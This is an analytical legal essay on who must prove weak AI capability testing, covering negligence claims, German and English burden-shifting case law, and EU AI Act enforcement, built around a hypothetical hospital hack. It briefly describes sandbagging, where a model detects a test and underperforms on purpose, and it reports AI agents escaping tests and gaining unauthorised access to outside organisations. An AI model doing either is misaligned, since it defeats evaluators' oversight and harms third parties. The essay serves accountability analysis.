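In these disputes, the FTC can investigate only unfair or deceptive practices. It has long held that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. If a developer told customers that its model was poor at hacking, but had tested it with only one attempt per task and no tools, the FTC could argue that the developer lacked a reasonable basis for the claim. The argument is weaker if the test score appeared only in a technical safety report that few consumers read.

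### State attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws, and most can demand evidence before suing. Florida's attorney general, for example, can subpoena witnesses and documents if there is reason to believe a company has broken the state's law on unfair and deceptive practices. In the worked case, a state attorney general could use such a power to demand the same settings and logs that the FTC could, if the state's law covered the conduct under investigation.

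Several of these officials have already sued over AI products. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names OpenAI and Sam Altman as defendants. A group of other state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it misled users about the safety of its chatbot. Once an attorney general has sued, they can also use ordinary discovery.

There are fifty states, so a developer that persuades one state's office to drop its questions may still have to answer another's. This makes it more likely that some office will ask about elicitation, but the developer may have to produce similar records many times. States could reduce that burden by investigating together and agreeing on a single set of requests.

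### What private claimants can get from an investigation

The hospital generally cannot get the developer's files from the FTC, because federal law prevents the agency from giving private parties material it obtained through an investigative demand unless the company that supplied it consents. The material is also exempt from freedom of information requests. The FTC can share it with state attorneys general who agree to keep it confidential. Access to a state's own files depends on that state's public records law.

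The developer still has the originals, though, and the hospital can request them in its own lawsuit. The developer can't refuse on the ground that it gave copies to the FTC, and having already found the records for the agency weakens any complaint about the cost of finding them. The hospital should still name the test records it wants, because some judges consider a request for everything a company gave the government too broad and reject it.

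If the FTC or a state sues, its public complaint might reveal that the developer made only one attempt per task. The hospital could then allege the same fact, making its claim much less likely to be dismissed as implausible before discovery. Judges disagree about how far a claimant may rely on another party's untested allegations, so the hospital should look for support elsewhere, such as in documents filed with the court. A settlement would help less if the developer paid without admitting anything and the test records stayed confidential.

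An early investigation could also preserve the logs. If the FTC demanded them in April 2027, the developer would have to suspend its routine deletion, and destroying them to obstruct the investigation would be a federal crime. The hospital might not be able to rely on this duty to preserve under Rule 37(e), because the developer was not yet expecting the hospital's lawsuit. But the logs would probably still exist when the hospital asked for them.

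## When the missing evidence is a test that was never run

Preserving logs does not help if the developer never ran the test that would have revealed the danger. In the worked case, handing over all forty transcripts would not show what the model could do with tools and more attempts. If the developer has retired that version of the model, nobody can run the missing test.

Courts have dealt with missing measurements before, in claims about noisy workplaces, medical treatment and exploding bottles.

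### Noise that nobody measured

Thomas Keefe was a ship's cook for more than 35 years. Manx Radio's *Steam Packet loses compensation battle* reports that a 2004 test showed he had hearing loss caused by noise, and that his widow continued his claim against the Isle of Man Steam Packet Company. The company had never measured the noise on its ships and had disposed of them all before the claim began. The trial judge found that Keefe's side had not proved the noise was excessive.

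The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010) and awarded Mrs Keefe £3,000 plus interest. Lord Justice Longmore reasoned that an employer that fails in its duty to measure noise can hardly assert that the noise was acceptable. He said the court should judge the claimant's evidence "benevolently" and the defendant's "critically", and that a defendant whose breach of duty made proof difficult or impossible "must run the risk of adverse factual findings". His reasoning appears in a later High Court judgment, *Mackenzie v Alcoa Manufacturing (GB) Ltd* (Garnham, 2019).

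This is weaker than a presumption, because the burden of proof stays with the claimant. Keefe gave quite detailed evidence of the noise, while a captain said in more general terms that the ships were not that noisy. The missing measurements were a reason to believe Keefe. A claimant with no evidence would probably still lose. In *Wiesniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority*, a 1998 case about absent witnesses, the Court of Appeal required some evidence on the point, "however weak", before a judge could draw an adverse inference.

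### How later courts limited *Keefe*

Brian Mackenzie worked as an electrician at an aluminium factory in Swansea in the 1960s and 1970s, and later sued over his hearing loss. The factory's owner produced no noise surveys. An engineer with readings from another aluminium plant thought Mackenzie's average exposure was unlikely to have regularly exceeded the level then considered dangerous, and the trial judge accepted this. According to Cedrec's *Appeal against decision for noise-induced hearing loss allowed* (2020), the judge also accepted that the factory's surveys might have been lost over the decades.

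Garnham disagreed and found for Mackenzie, but the Court of Appeal overturned his decision in December 2019. *Lost in Time* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Keoghs, called the reversal good news for defendants because it prevented an extension of *Keefe*.

The Court of Appeal narrowed the argument further in *Alexander Johnstone v Fawcett's Garage (Newbury) Limited* (Coulson, Davies and Zacaroli, 2025). The case concerned Elaine Johnstone, who worked in a garage's office in the 1980s and died of mesothelioma. Her husband argued that the garage should have kept records of asbestos in the air. Because it had none, he said, the court should adopt his expert's estimate of a mechanic's exposure, which was nearly five times the estimate by the garage's expert.

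The judges called the inference he wanted "draconian" and refused it. The duty to keep those records began only in the last 12 to 18 months of Mrs Johnstone's employment, and the records would have covered the workshop, not her office across the yard. His expert's figures also contradicted the trial judge's findings about the mechanic's working day. Coulson and colleagues thought *Keefe* most relevant when the two sides dispute the facts and one side's failure to produce evidence has hampered the other.

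They also repeated a test from *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), under which a judge considers how closely the breach of duty is connected to the missing evidence, what the other evidence shows, and what further evidence the parties might have produced.

### *Keefe* in the worked case

If the hospital were in Leeds, it could use *Keefe* in its negligence claim to argue that the developer had a duty to test properly, breached it, and can't benefit from the lack of a better score. The judge would then treat the university's 24 out of 40 generously and the developer's 4 out of 40 sceptically.

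The argument is strongest if the developer has retired the model, because the Steam Packet Company's ships were no longer available either. If the model is still available, the developer will say the hospital could have tested it. The developer could also borrow the engineer's method from *Mackenzie* and offer the scores of similar models that somebody did test thoroughly.

*Johnstone* suggests another limit. The missing air records in that case would not have shown how much dust reached the office. Likewise, a hacking test would not have shown whether the attacker used the model or could have carried out the attack without it. *Keefe* can therefore help the hospital prove what the model could do, but it is little help in proving what happened during the attack.

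The hospital would also have to prove that the developer had a duty to run a stronger test by March 2027. Garnham's decision was overturned on appeal, but his judgment shows how official advice can become a duty. Under a 1963 government booklet, employers were to consider a noise survey if they answered yes to several of six questions, such as whether workers struggled to hear each other. In 1968 a new edition reduced this to one question. Garnham allowed employers two years to absorb the change and find specialists, so he dated the duty from 1970.

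If a court allowed the same two years after the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice, the duty would begin four months after the developer released its model. Two years seems far too long. Factory owners in 1968 had to find a consultant and wait for a report, whereas a frontier developer already employs people who can change the number of attempts in a configuration file. A court also wouldn't need to allow any such period where a statute already requires the test.

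### The test a doctor should have ordered

German law goes further than *Keefe* when a doctor omits a test. A patient ordinarily has to prove that the doctor's mistake caused her injury. Under section 630h(5) of the German Civil Code, the court presumes that it did if the mistake was gross and generally capable of causing that kind of injury. The same presumption applies if the doctor failed to carry out a medically necessary test in time, or to preserve its result, and two further conditions are met:

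- The test would, with sufficient probability, have produced a result that called for further action.
- Failing to take that action would have been a gross error.

German courts read "sufficient probability" as more than 50%. A gross error is a clear breach of established medical rules that is objectively incomprehensible. Omitting the test need not itself be a gross error.

Suppose a doctor sends a patient with chest pain home without doing an ECG. If the ECG would probably have shown a heart attack, and no competent doctor would have ignored that result, the court presumes that the omission caused the damage to her heart. The doctor then has to prove that prompt treatment would not have prevented the damage.

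The hospital's claim against the developer failed because the three links between the weak test and the attack probably did not all hold. Under a rule modelled on section 630h(5), the hospital would have to show only that the first link was more likely than not to hold, and the earlier figure of 0.8 is enough. The court would then decide whether ignoring a high score would have been inexcusable, instead of speculating about what this developer's managers would have done with one. If so, the court would presume the rest, and the developer would have to prove that the attack would have succeeded anyway.

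The parties can dispute each condition. The hospital can argue that a stronger test was necessary by citing the EU AI Act's duty to evaluate the most capable models, if that duty covers this one, and the recommendations of Wei and colleagues. The university's result is good evidence of what such a test would have shown, but only if the tools the university used existed before March 2027.

The last condition is the hardest for the hospital. The gross error would be releasing a model that is good at hacking with safeguards designed for a harmless one. Releasing such a model is not a gross error in itself, since defenders use them too. If the developer's own policy required extra safeguards above, say, 15 out of 40, ignoring a score of 24 would be very hard to excuse. Without such a policy, experts would argue about what the score means. Meta's tests showed that a high score on practice tasks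 does not prove that a model is dangerous.

Section 630h(5) covers only medical treatment, but in 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice extended the presumption for gross errors to a home emergency-call service and to lifeguards at a bathing lake, because their duties, like those of doctors, protected life and health. The injured patient could argue that the presumption should also cover AI developers. However, a developer sells a general tool and has never dealt with the patient, whereas a lifeguard watches over particular swimmers. The hospital would find this argument even harder to make, since its main loss is revenue.

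The court has been less willing to relax the ordinary rules in claims against manufacturers. Lenz and Bertram, lawyers who represent producers, describe an August 2023 ruling under the old product liability law. A woman sued over an artificial hip that had broken, and she lost because she had not proved it was defective.

The California Supreme Court shifted the burden in a comparable way in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that state law required when there was no lifeguard. Nobody saw what happened. The court reasoned that a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so the motel had to prove that the lack of one did not cause the deaths. In the worked case, a proper test could similarly have prompted better safeguards and would have left a record.

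### Bottles that explode

Germany's Federal Court of Justice created another exception in 1988, in a case that Texas Law's *Tort Law* summarises. A reusable glass bottle of fizzy drink exploded and injured someone's eyes. The bottle might have been damaged after it left the factory. The court held that if this kind of defect typically arises within the producer's control, the producer may have to prove that it arose later, and must be able to provide data about the bottle's condition.

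The court has since explained that this is mainly a duty to check. It ruled in 1992 that a producer must run a procedure that establishes the condition of each bottle and, as far as is technically possible, removes the faulty ones, but need not list the result for every bottle. If the producer neglects this duty, the burden of proof can shift to it.

BGH (1995), a later ruling by the same court, is the closest of these cases to an elicitation dispute, because the producer had run a test and the question was whether it was strong enough. A bottle of mineral water exploded beside a nine-year-old girl and injured her eye. Before filling its bottles, the producer had tested each one at 5 bar, a third more pressure than the water would later exert. But producers tested ordinary bottles, which had thinner glass, at 5.5 to 6 bar, and even that did not eliminate all the dangerous ones. The court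 sent the girl's claim for pain and suffering back for a new hearing, partly because the lower court should have obtained expert evidence on whether 5 bar was adequate.

The court did not require the pressure test to burst every bottle with a hairline crack, as long as it significantly reduced the risk. But the court doubted that the factory's inspectors could spot a chip a few millimetres wide, because the factory processed 15,000 bottles an hour and they had to judge about four a second. Using the best available machine was also not enough if human inspectors could see faults that it missed. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend a weak automated test by saying that it was the best automated test available if skilled testers working by hand would have found the capability.

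The bottle cases concern when a defect arose, which can matter for AI models too. The developer in the worked case might say that its model was harmless in March 2027 and became dangerous only when other people built better tools for it, or when the attacker gave a downloaded copy extra training. Under the bottle rule, a developer that had skipped adequate tests would have to prove this. In claims under the Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer already has to prove that a defect probably arose later, so the rule would mainly help the hospital. The BGH drew the same distinction under the older law, where the girl needed the special rule for her fault-based claim but not for her claim for financial losses, which succeeded without it.

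### Which stronger test?

These analogies fail because the omitted test is harder to identify in AI cases. An employer can measure noise with a standard decibel meter, and a doctor knows which recording to order for a patient with chest pain. Eliciting a model's capabilities has no fixed protocol, and every developer omits some tests, because it could always make more attempts, use better tools or train the model further. If a court can choose any test in hindsight, it can nearly always find one that would have revealed the capability.

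The missing test result is also less directly related to the harm than a missing noise reading would be. A meter measures the noise that damages a worker's ears, but a score on practice tasks is only a proxy for a model's ability to attack a hospital.

A court could deal with the first problem by considering only the least demanding test a careful developer would have run at the time. In the worked case, that might mean common tools and ten attempts at each task, costing perhaps $4,000. The hospital meets the condition if the university reached 24 out of 40 with roughly those methods, but not if the university needed nine hundred attempts or months of extra training. In that case, the patient could still claim under the Directive.

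Wei and colleagues propose a more definite standard, which is to keep testing until the score stops rising. But a hacking score may keep rising beyond any sensible budget, so a court would have to add a limit on spending. It could base that limit on the bottle cases, in which the producer had to apply somewhat more pressure than the bottle would face in use. The court could similarly expect a developer to try somewhat harder than a likely attacker would.

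### When testing pays

Rules about missing tests also affect whether developers run them. Suppose a release carries a 5% chance of causing harm worth €100 million. Thorough testing costs €2 million and, for now, assume that it removes all liability. If claimants win 10% of the time against a developer that didn't test, its expected liability is

0.10 × 0.05 × €100 million = €0.5 million,

and it saves money by not testing. If they win 60% of the time, its expected liability is €3 million and testing pays. The break-even point is 40%.

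But a rule that helps claimants win more often may not have this effect. If claimants also win against developers that tested thoroughly, the incentive to test depends on how much more often they win against developers that didn't. If they win 60% of cases against developers that didn't test thoroughly and 25% against those that did, testing lowers expected liability by only €1.75 million, which is less than the test costs. This is a good reason to prefer a presumption that applies only when an adequate test is missing, as in section 630h(5), to one that applies whenever an AI model causes harm.

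More testing is not always worth its cost to society either. In the earlier hospital example, a better test had about a one-in-three chance of preventing the attack. With an expected harm of €5 million, the test would cost €2 million and bring a benefit of €1.68 million. If the developer were certain to act on a bad result, the benefit would rise to €2.4 million and the test would be worthwhile. A liability rule therefore has to encourage developers both to test and to act on the results.

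Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, argue that the burden of proof should be assigned to minimise the cost of producing evidence. This favours placing it on the party that can produce the evidence more cheaply. It also favours placing it on claimants if most defendants have behaved properly, so that those defendants don't have to keep proving it. For elicitation, the first consideration seems stronger, because a developer can save its test settings at almost no cost. Even a careful developer would therefore spend little to prove that it ran the test.

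Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) questions the usual "more likely than not" standard and argues that the best threshold of proof depends on how well it deters harmful conduct and how much useful conduct it discourages. A low threshold would make sense when the omitted test was cheap, since few developers would abandon a useful model to avoid spending $4,000. It would be harder to justify when the test required millions of dollars of extra training.

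### Fear of alarming results

The calculation assumed that testing removes liability, but testing can instead create it. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability creates a document that a claimant's lawyer will later read to the court. If not knowing about the capability carries less legal risk, a rational developer may choose not to run the test.

Wendy Wagner (1997) made this argument about chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*. Because victims had to prove that a product caused their illness, manufacturers had good reason not to find out whether it did. She proposed presuming causation against manufacturers that had failed to do basic safety tests. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) argue in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that if firms must disclose whatever they learn, some will learn less. In their model, this happens when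 firms are liable only for negligence. It does not happen under strict liability, because firms must pay for the harm whatever they disclose.

The developer might benefit from not running a test, even though the injured patient's claim under the Directive is a form of strict liability and ignorance should in theory give the developer no advantage. The patient has to prove a defect, and an alarming test result would help her do so.

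Now suppose the test costs only €100,000 and reveals the capability. The developer adds safeguards that halve the chance of harm to 2.5%, but its record of the result raises the claimants' chance of winning to 80%. The table shows the developer's expected liability plus the cost of the test, on the assumption that deleting the result leaves claimants in the same position as if there had been no test.

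| What the developer does | If claimants win 10% of cases without a test record | If claimants win 60% of cases without a test record |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | €0.5 million | €3.0 million |
| Tests, adds safeguards and keeps the result | €2.1 million | €2.1 million |
| Tests, adds safeguards and deletes the result | €0.35 million | €1.6 million |

The worry about alarming results is justified in the first column, where an honest developer that tests and halves the danger pays four times as much as one that never tested. A presumption against developers without adequate tests reverses this by making not testing the most expensive choice. But testing and then deleting the result is the cheapest choice in both columns.

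### What record-keeping duties add

A duty to keep records can remove the advantage of deleting them, but only if the penalty for breaking the duty is large enough. In the example, claimants win 80% of the time against a developer with an alarming record, so they would have to win at least that often against a developer with no record. Alternatively, a regulator could fine the developer for the missing logs.

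German medical law has a rule of this kind. Doctors must record important tests and their results, and keep the file for ten years after treatment ends. If a necessary test is not in the file, or the doctor discarded the file too early, the court presumes the doctor did not do the test. The doctor can call witnesses to prove otherwise, but a nurse is unlikely to remember one patient's test years later. The patient can then rely on section 630h(5), if its other conditions are met. A developer under a similar rule could not avoid the presumption by testifying that it had run further tests and kept no logs.

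A duty to keep records without a duty to test could make matters worse. A developer that tested thoroughly would have to preserve the evidence against it, while one that never tested would have nothing to keep. The developer would be back in the first column of the table, but unable to delete results, so it would do best not to test.

How long the duty lasts also matters. In *Johnstone*, the asbestos regulations required employers to keep air records for at least five years, or for thirty if exposure was high enough. Nobody had shown that exposure was that high, so the garage could lawfully have destroyed any records in the mid-1990s, and their absence at a trial in 2023 proved nothing. A developer that is allowed to delete its test logs after six months could make the same argument about an attack in the seventh month. Since the patient has three years to sue, the developer would need to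 keep its logs for at least three years after withdrawing the model.

Good records also make it easier to tell whether a developer never ran a test or ran it and lost the results. Mackenzie's trial judge could not tell which had happened at the factory, and the uncertainty helped the factory's owner. If a developer had to keep its logs for a fixed period, a court could treat a gap within that period as evidence that it never ran the test. A developer that had tested properly could avoid the presumption by producing the logs.

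## Who must prove what in EU AI Act enforcement

EU law already requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them and document the tests. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches this duty, even if the model has hurt nobody. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. A developer under investigation has to hand over its records and give the Office's testers access to its model, but the Commission still has to prove a breach before it can fine the developer for weak testing.

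### The duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly those near the frontier of capability that could do large-scale harm in the EU. Their providers, the companies that put them on the market, must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The article also requires providers to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

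The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer can rebut the presumption with substantiated arguments that its model is an exception, which might include a low hacking score. But the developer bears the burden of proof, so the Commission can reject that argument simply because a score of 4 out of 40 on single attempts is weak evidence of what the model can do. Below the threshold, the Commission has to justify including the model.

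The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that deals with these models, includes a statement by its lead drafters, who assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The model in the worked case is assumed to be above that threshold.

Article 55 does not mention elicitation or set how many attempts a proper test needs. An argument about whether the 40 runs were good enough would therefore start from the Code.

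### What the Code expects of a test

Appendix 3.2 of the Code sets the standard for elicitation, and Appendix 3.4 sets out the resources testers should have. The first four rows of the table come from Appendix 3.2 and the others from Appendix 3.4.

| What a signatory promises | The test in the worked case |
|---|---|
| State-of-the-art techniques that minimise under-elicitation, such as more computing time, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts | One attempt per task and no tools |
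| Techniques that minimise deception by the model | Unknown |
| Elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could manage | Weaker than a university team's work with common tools |
| Conditions that match the model's expected use, including its tools and scaffolds | No tools, though customers will probably connect the model to some |
| Enough time, for example at least 20 business days for most risks and methods | Unknown, though forty single attempts need not take long |
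| Access to the version with the fewest safeguards | Unknown |
| Enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers to find bugs and refusals that lower the score | No reruns |

The promise about deception deals with sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and does badly on purpose. Extra attempts cannot solve this problem because the model can do badly on every one. To detect it, testers might fine-tune the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps.

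The standard of matching likely misusers is less precise than it sounds, because the result depends on which misusers the developer has in mind. Matching criminals who use common tools and try repeatedly is cheap, but matching a foreign intelligence service might cost millions. The Code ties the standard to the risk scenarios the developer has described, so a developer that describes only unskilled attackers faces an easy test. The Commission would then have to challenge both the scenario and the test.

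The developer could call its 40 runs a "lighter-touch" evaluation, which the Code allows during development without requiring the standards in the table. But signatories also promise a full risk assessment before release, so this defence works only if the developer also ran a better test. The Code accepts less than the state of the art if a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out the risk, but a score of 4 out of 40 with no tools is far from conclusive.

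The two appendices don't set a number of attempts or a token budget. This keeps the Code from going out of date, but it means the Commission has to show what a proper test in March 2027 would have involved. Wei and colleagues' rule of testing until the score stops rising would give the Commission a more definite standard to argue from.

### Signatories and providers outside the Code

Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but it gets a presumption of compliance only if it follows a harmonised standard, an official European technical standard written to support a law. A signatory still benefits because it knows what the Commission will look for, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

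Signing also has a disadvantage for the developer in the worked case. Breaking a commitment in the Code does not automatically breach Article 55, but the developer would have to explain why a test that fell short of that commitment was still adequate.

A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. In guidelines that month, the Commission suggested that such providers compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information and access. Such a provider could argue, for instance, that skilled hackers tested its model by hand for six weeks, and that this would find as much as thousands of automated attempts. It would need the hackers' records to support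 the claim.

The word "demonstrate" shifts at least the burden of production to the provider, because a provider that offers no account of its testing has probably failed to do what the Act requires. It is harder to say how far the word shifts the burden of proof when the provider gives a credible account and experts disagree about whether its method was adequate.

The better reading, at least when the Commission wants to impose a fine, is that a provider using an alternative to the voluntary code must explain and document its method, and the Commission must then prove it inadequate. The Commission could argue by analogy with competition law that the provider must prove its method good enough. Under an EU competition regulation, the authority must prove that an agreement restricts competition, and the companies must then prove that its benefits justify it. But those companies are defending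 conduct already shown to be restrictive, whereas a provider does nothing wrong by staying outside a voluntary code. The EU courts have not ruled on this question.

### From the first request to a fine

Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act set out the procedure, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the details. The Commission does not have to use every step.

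| Step | What the Commission must show | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Why it needs the information to assess compliance | Answer correctly and completely |
| Access to the model (Article 92) | That the information it has is insufficient, or that it is investigating a systemic risk | Give the access specified, without technical obstacles |
| Interim measures | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and a prima facie breach | Obey, or challenge the order in court |
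| Request for risk-reducing measures (Article 93) | Serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, based on its evaluation | Take the measures, or offer binding commitments |
| Preliminary findings | The breach it alleges and the evidence for it | Nothing, but it may reply within a period of at least 21 days |
| Fine (Article 101) | A breach, committed intentionally or negligently | Nothing, though silence is risky |

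In the worked case, the AI Office could begin in April 2027 by asking for the settings and transcripts of the 40 runs. It does not first have to present a plausible claim, as the patient must in court. If the developer signed the Code, the Office should already have a report on the model with a few randomly chosen transcripts from each relevant evaluation, and these might reveal the missing tools. An employee could also tip off the Office. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

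The Office's power to ask questions is limited. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU Court held that the Commission may compel a company to supply facts and documents, even damaging ones, but not to give answers that would admit the breach the Commission has to prove. The Office could therefore ask how many attempts the developer made at each task, but probably not whether the developer under-elicited the model.

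If the answers are insufficient, the Office can test the model itself. This is a large advantage over the patient, whose right to disclosure does not cover tests that nobody has run. Under the Implementing Regulation, the Office's access can match that of the developer's own staff and include the model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour). With the weights, the Office's testers could fine-tune the model as well as prompt it. They can also require the developer to switch off logging of their activity.

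*Article 92* of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. A developer that promptly sends transcripts showing one attempt per task and no tools could therefore argue that the Office knows exactly how it tested the model and doesn't need the weights. The Office's best reply is that Article 92 also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, such as a model that may be far better at hacking than its developer reported.

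The Office may not have the staff to do this often. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, published before the powers took effect, reports that 40 staff work on AI safety. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. That will rule out some of the people who know the most about elicitation, since many independent testers work with these companies.

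### Orders before the case is proved

Suppose the Office's own test in June 2027 gives a score of 24 out of 40, and the model's safeguards prove easy to get around. The Commission could order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping the model off the market. It would need only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning one that looks well founded on the evidence so far. In the worked case, such an order could come before the attack on the hospital, while a fine two years later would be too late to help the patient.

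The developer might argue that the Commission has given itself this power. The Implementing Regulation cites two provisions of the Act as its legal basis. They allow detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings for fines, but arguably not on stopping sales. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Only the EU courts can settle this, and a developer that could lose all of a product's European revenue has a strong reason to go to court.

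To avoid a dispute, a developer can offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make the developer's promises binding and close the matter. If the problem is a weak test, the obvious offer is to run a proper one and add safeguards if the score is high. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks its promises or gave misleading information.

### The developer's reply

Before fining the developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Commission sets a deadline of at least 21 days and may ignore anything that arrives later. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence.

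Three weeks is enough time to explain a test but not to run a good one, since the Code gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as suitable for most evaluations. A developer that wants to answer the Office's result of 24 out of 40 with its own careful test would need an extension, which the Commission can grant on a reasoned request. If the Commission refused one in a dispute over elicitation, the refusal would look unfair, and the developer could raise that in court.

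The developer also gets access to the Commission's file, but only after the preliminary findings. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read everything else, except the Commission's internal documents. This access matters because the Office's score also depends on elicitation. The developer's experts should check how many attempts the testers made, which tools they used and whether an attacker could have had those tools. Confidentiality may complicate this check if the testers used hacking methods that are dangerous to circulate. In exceptional cases, the Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to withhold a document if disclosure would do too much harm to whoever supplied it.

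### Why the Commission must still prove the breach

The Act does not expressly allocate the burden of proof for fines, but competition law clearly supports placing it on the authority seeking the fine. In *Hüls v Commission* (1999), the EU Court held that the presumption of innocence applies to competition cases that can end in fines. Article 48 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the same presumption, and it would be hard to justify giving a company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover for poor testing less protection than one accused of fixing prices.

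*E.ON Energie v Commission* (2012) shows how this works when one side knows more than the other. Competition inspectors sealed a door at the energy company's offices overnight, and in the morning the seal showed signs of having been opened. E.ON suggested innocent causes, such as the age of the seal. The Court confirmed that the company had to get the benefit of any doubt. But the Commission had produced enough evidence that someone broke the seal, so E.ON had to support its explanation with evidence. It could not, and the Court upheld the €38 million fine.

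The transcripts could play a similar role in the worked case. Once the Commission shows that the developer made single attempts without tools, the developer has to explain why that was adequate or prove that it ran a better test. It would probably lose if it said nothing, but it wins if it gives a credible explanation and the judges remain in doubt.

To fine the developer for weak testing, the Commission would have to establish four things: that Article 55 covers the model, what the state of the art required in March 2027, that the developer's test fell short of it, and that the shortfall was at least negligent. With good records, coverage and the shortfall should be straightforward to establish. Evidence that single-attempt tests were common would not settle what the state of the art was, and the recommendation by Wei and colleagues was almost two years old by then.

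Having to prove negligence should not add much to the enforcer's burden of proof. In competition cases, it is usually enough that the company could not have been unaware of the nature of its conduct, and a frontier developer can hardly have been unaware that a model does better with tools and more attempts. The requirement would, however, protect a developer that missed a technique published the week before release.

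Unlike the hospital in its negligence claim, the Commission does not have to prove that a better test would have changed anything. But it has no presumption like the ones that help the patient, so it could lose on evenly balanced evidence, while the patient could still win on defectiveness.

This will matter most in closer cases. Suppose another developer made five attempts per task with common tools but did no fine-tuning, and missed a capability that fine-tuning would have revealed. Respectable experts could disagree about whether the state of the art required fine-tuning. The Commission could then press for better tests and safeguards, but it probably could not justify a fine.

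### Fines for withheld or misleading answers

A developer that refuses to answer the Commission can be punished under the Act for the refusal itself. But the Act contains no rule that presumes weak testing from a refusal, unlike the presumption of a defect when a manufacturer disobeys a disclosure order.

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is the higher one for developers with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaching Article 55, failing to answer a request, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and refusing access to the model. Competition law, by contrast, sets a maximum of 10% of turnover for a cartel but only 1% for a misleading answer.

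A developer has a financial incentive to disclose its test logs only if the fine for refusing or misleading the Commission is large enough. Suppose the Commission would fine a developer €100 million for weak testing, and has an 80% chance of proving the breach with the full logs and a 30% chance without them. Handing over the logs then costs the developer €80 million on average, while refusing costs €30 million plus the fine for refusing. Disclosure is cheaper only if that fine exceeds €50 million. If the developer sends a misleading answer and the Commission discovers this only half the time, the fine for misleading it has to exceed €100 million. (This ignores the chance that discovering the lie also exposes the weak test, which would make lying less attractive.) Capping fines for misleading answers at a tenth of the fine for the breach would therefore make them too small to deter lying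 in this example, but Article 101 lets the Commission impose a large enough fine.

In 2017, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during Facebook's takeover of WhatsApp. Facebook had said that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services, although its staff knew that this was possible. The Commission did not have to show that the takeover harmed competition, and it did not withdraw its approval. Although large, the fine was a small fraction of what Facebook paid for WhatsApp.

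These fines only partly make up for the missing presumption, because the Commission can fine a developer and still not learn how it tested. The fines also do not apply when records are missing for honest reasons. For example, a developer that deleted its logs under a six-month policy before any request arrived has not refused to supply anything.

The duty to document helps more with that problem. Article 55 requires providers to document their adversarial testing, so a developer with no record of it may be in breach for that reason alone. The Commission does not then have to prove what the lost logs contained. Signatories of the Code also promise to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release. The description need not include every transcript, but it should show the number of attempts and the tools used.

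### The first requests

The AI Office's first cases arose from tests from which AI agents escaped. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

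Accounts differ on when the Office sent its first formal requests. Mätzler, who represents providers, gives the date as 24 August 2026. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also describes that week as the first use of the new powers. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests in October.

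The Commission therefore first used the powers in August. The October requests were probably a second round for the two companies, since Bloomberg's sources describe specific questions about the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU. Alternatively, October may just be when the earlier requests to these companies became public, since the Commission's Henna Virkkunen discussed the requests in her Dublin speech on 14 October.

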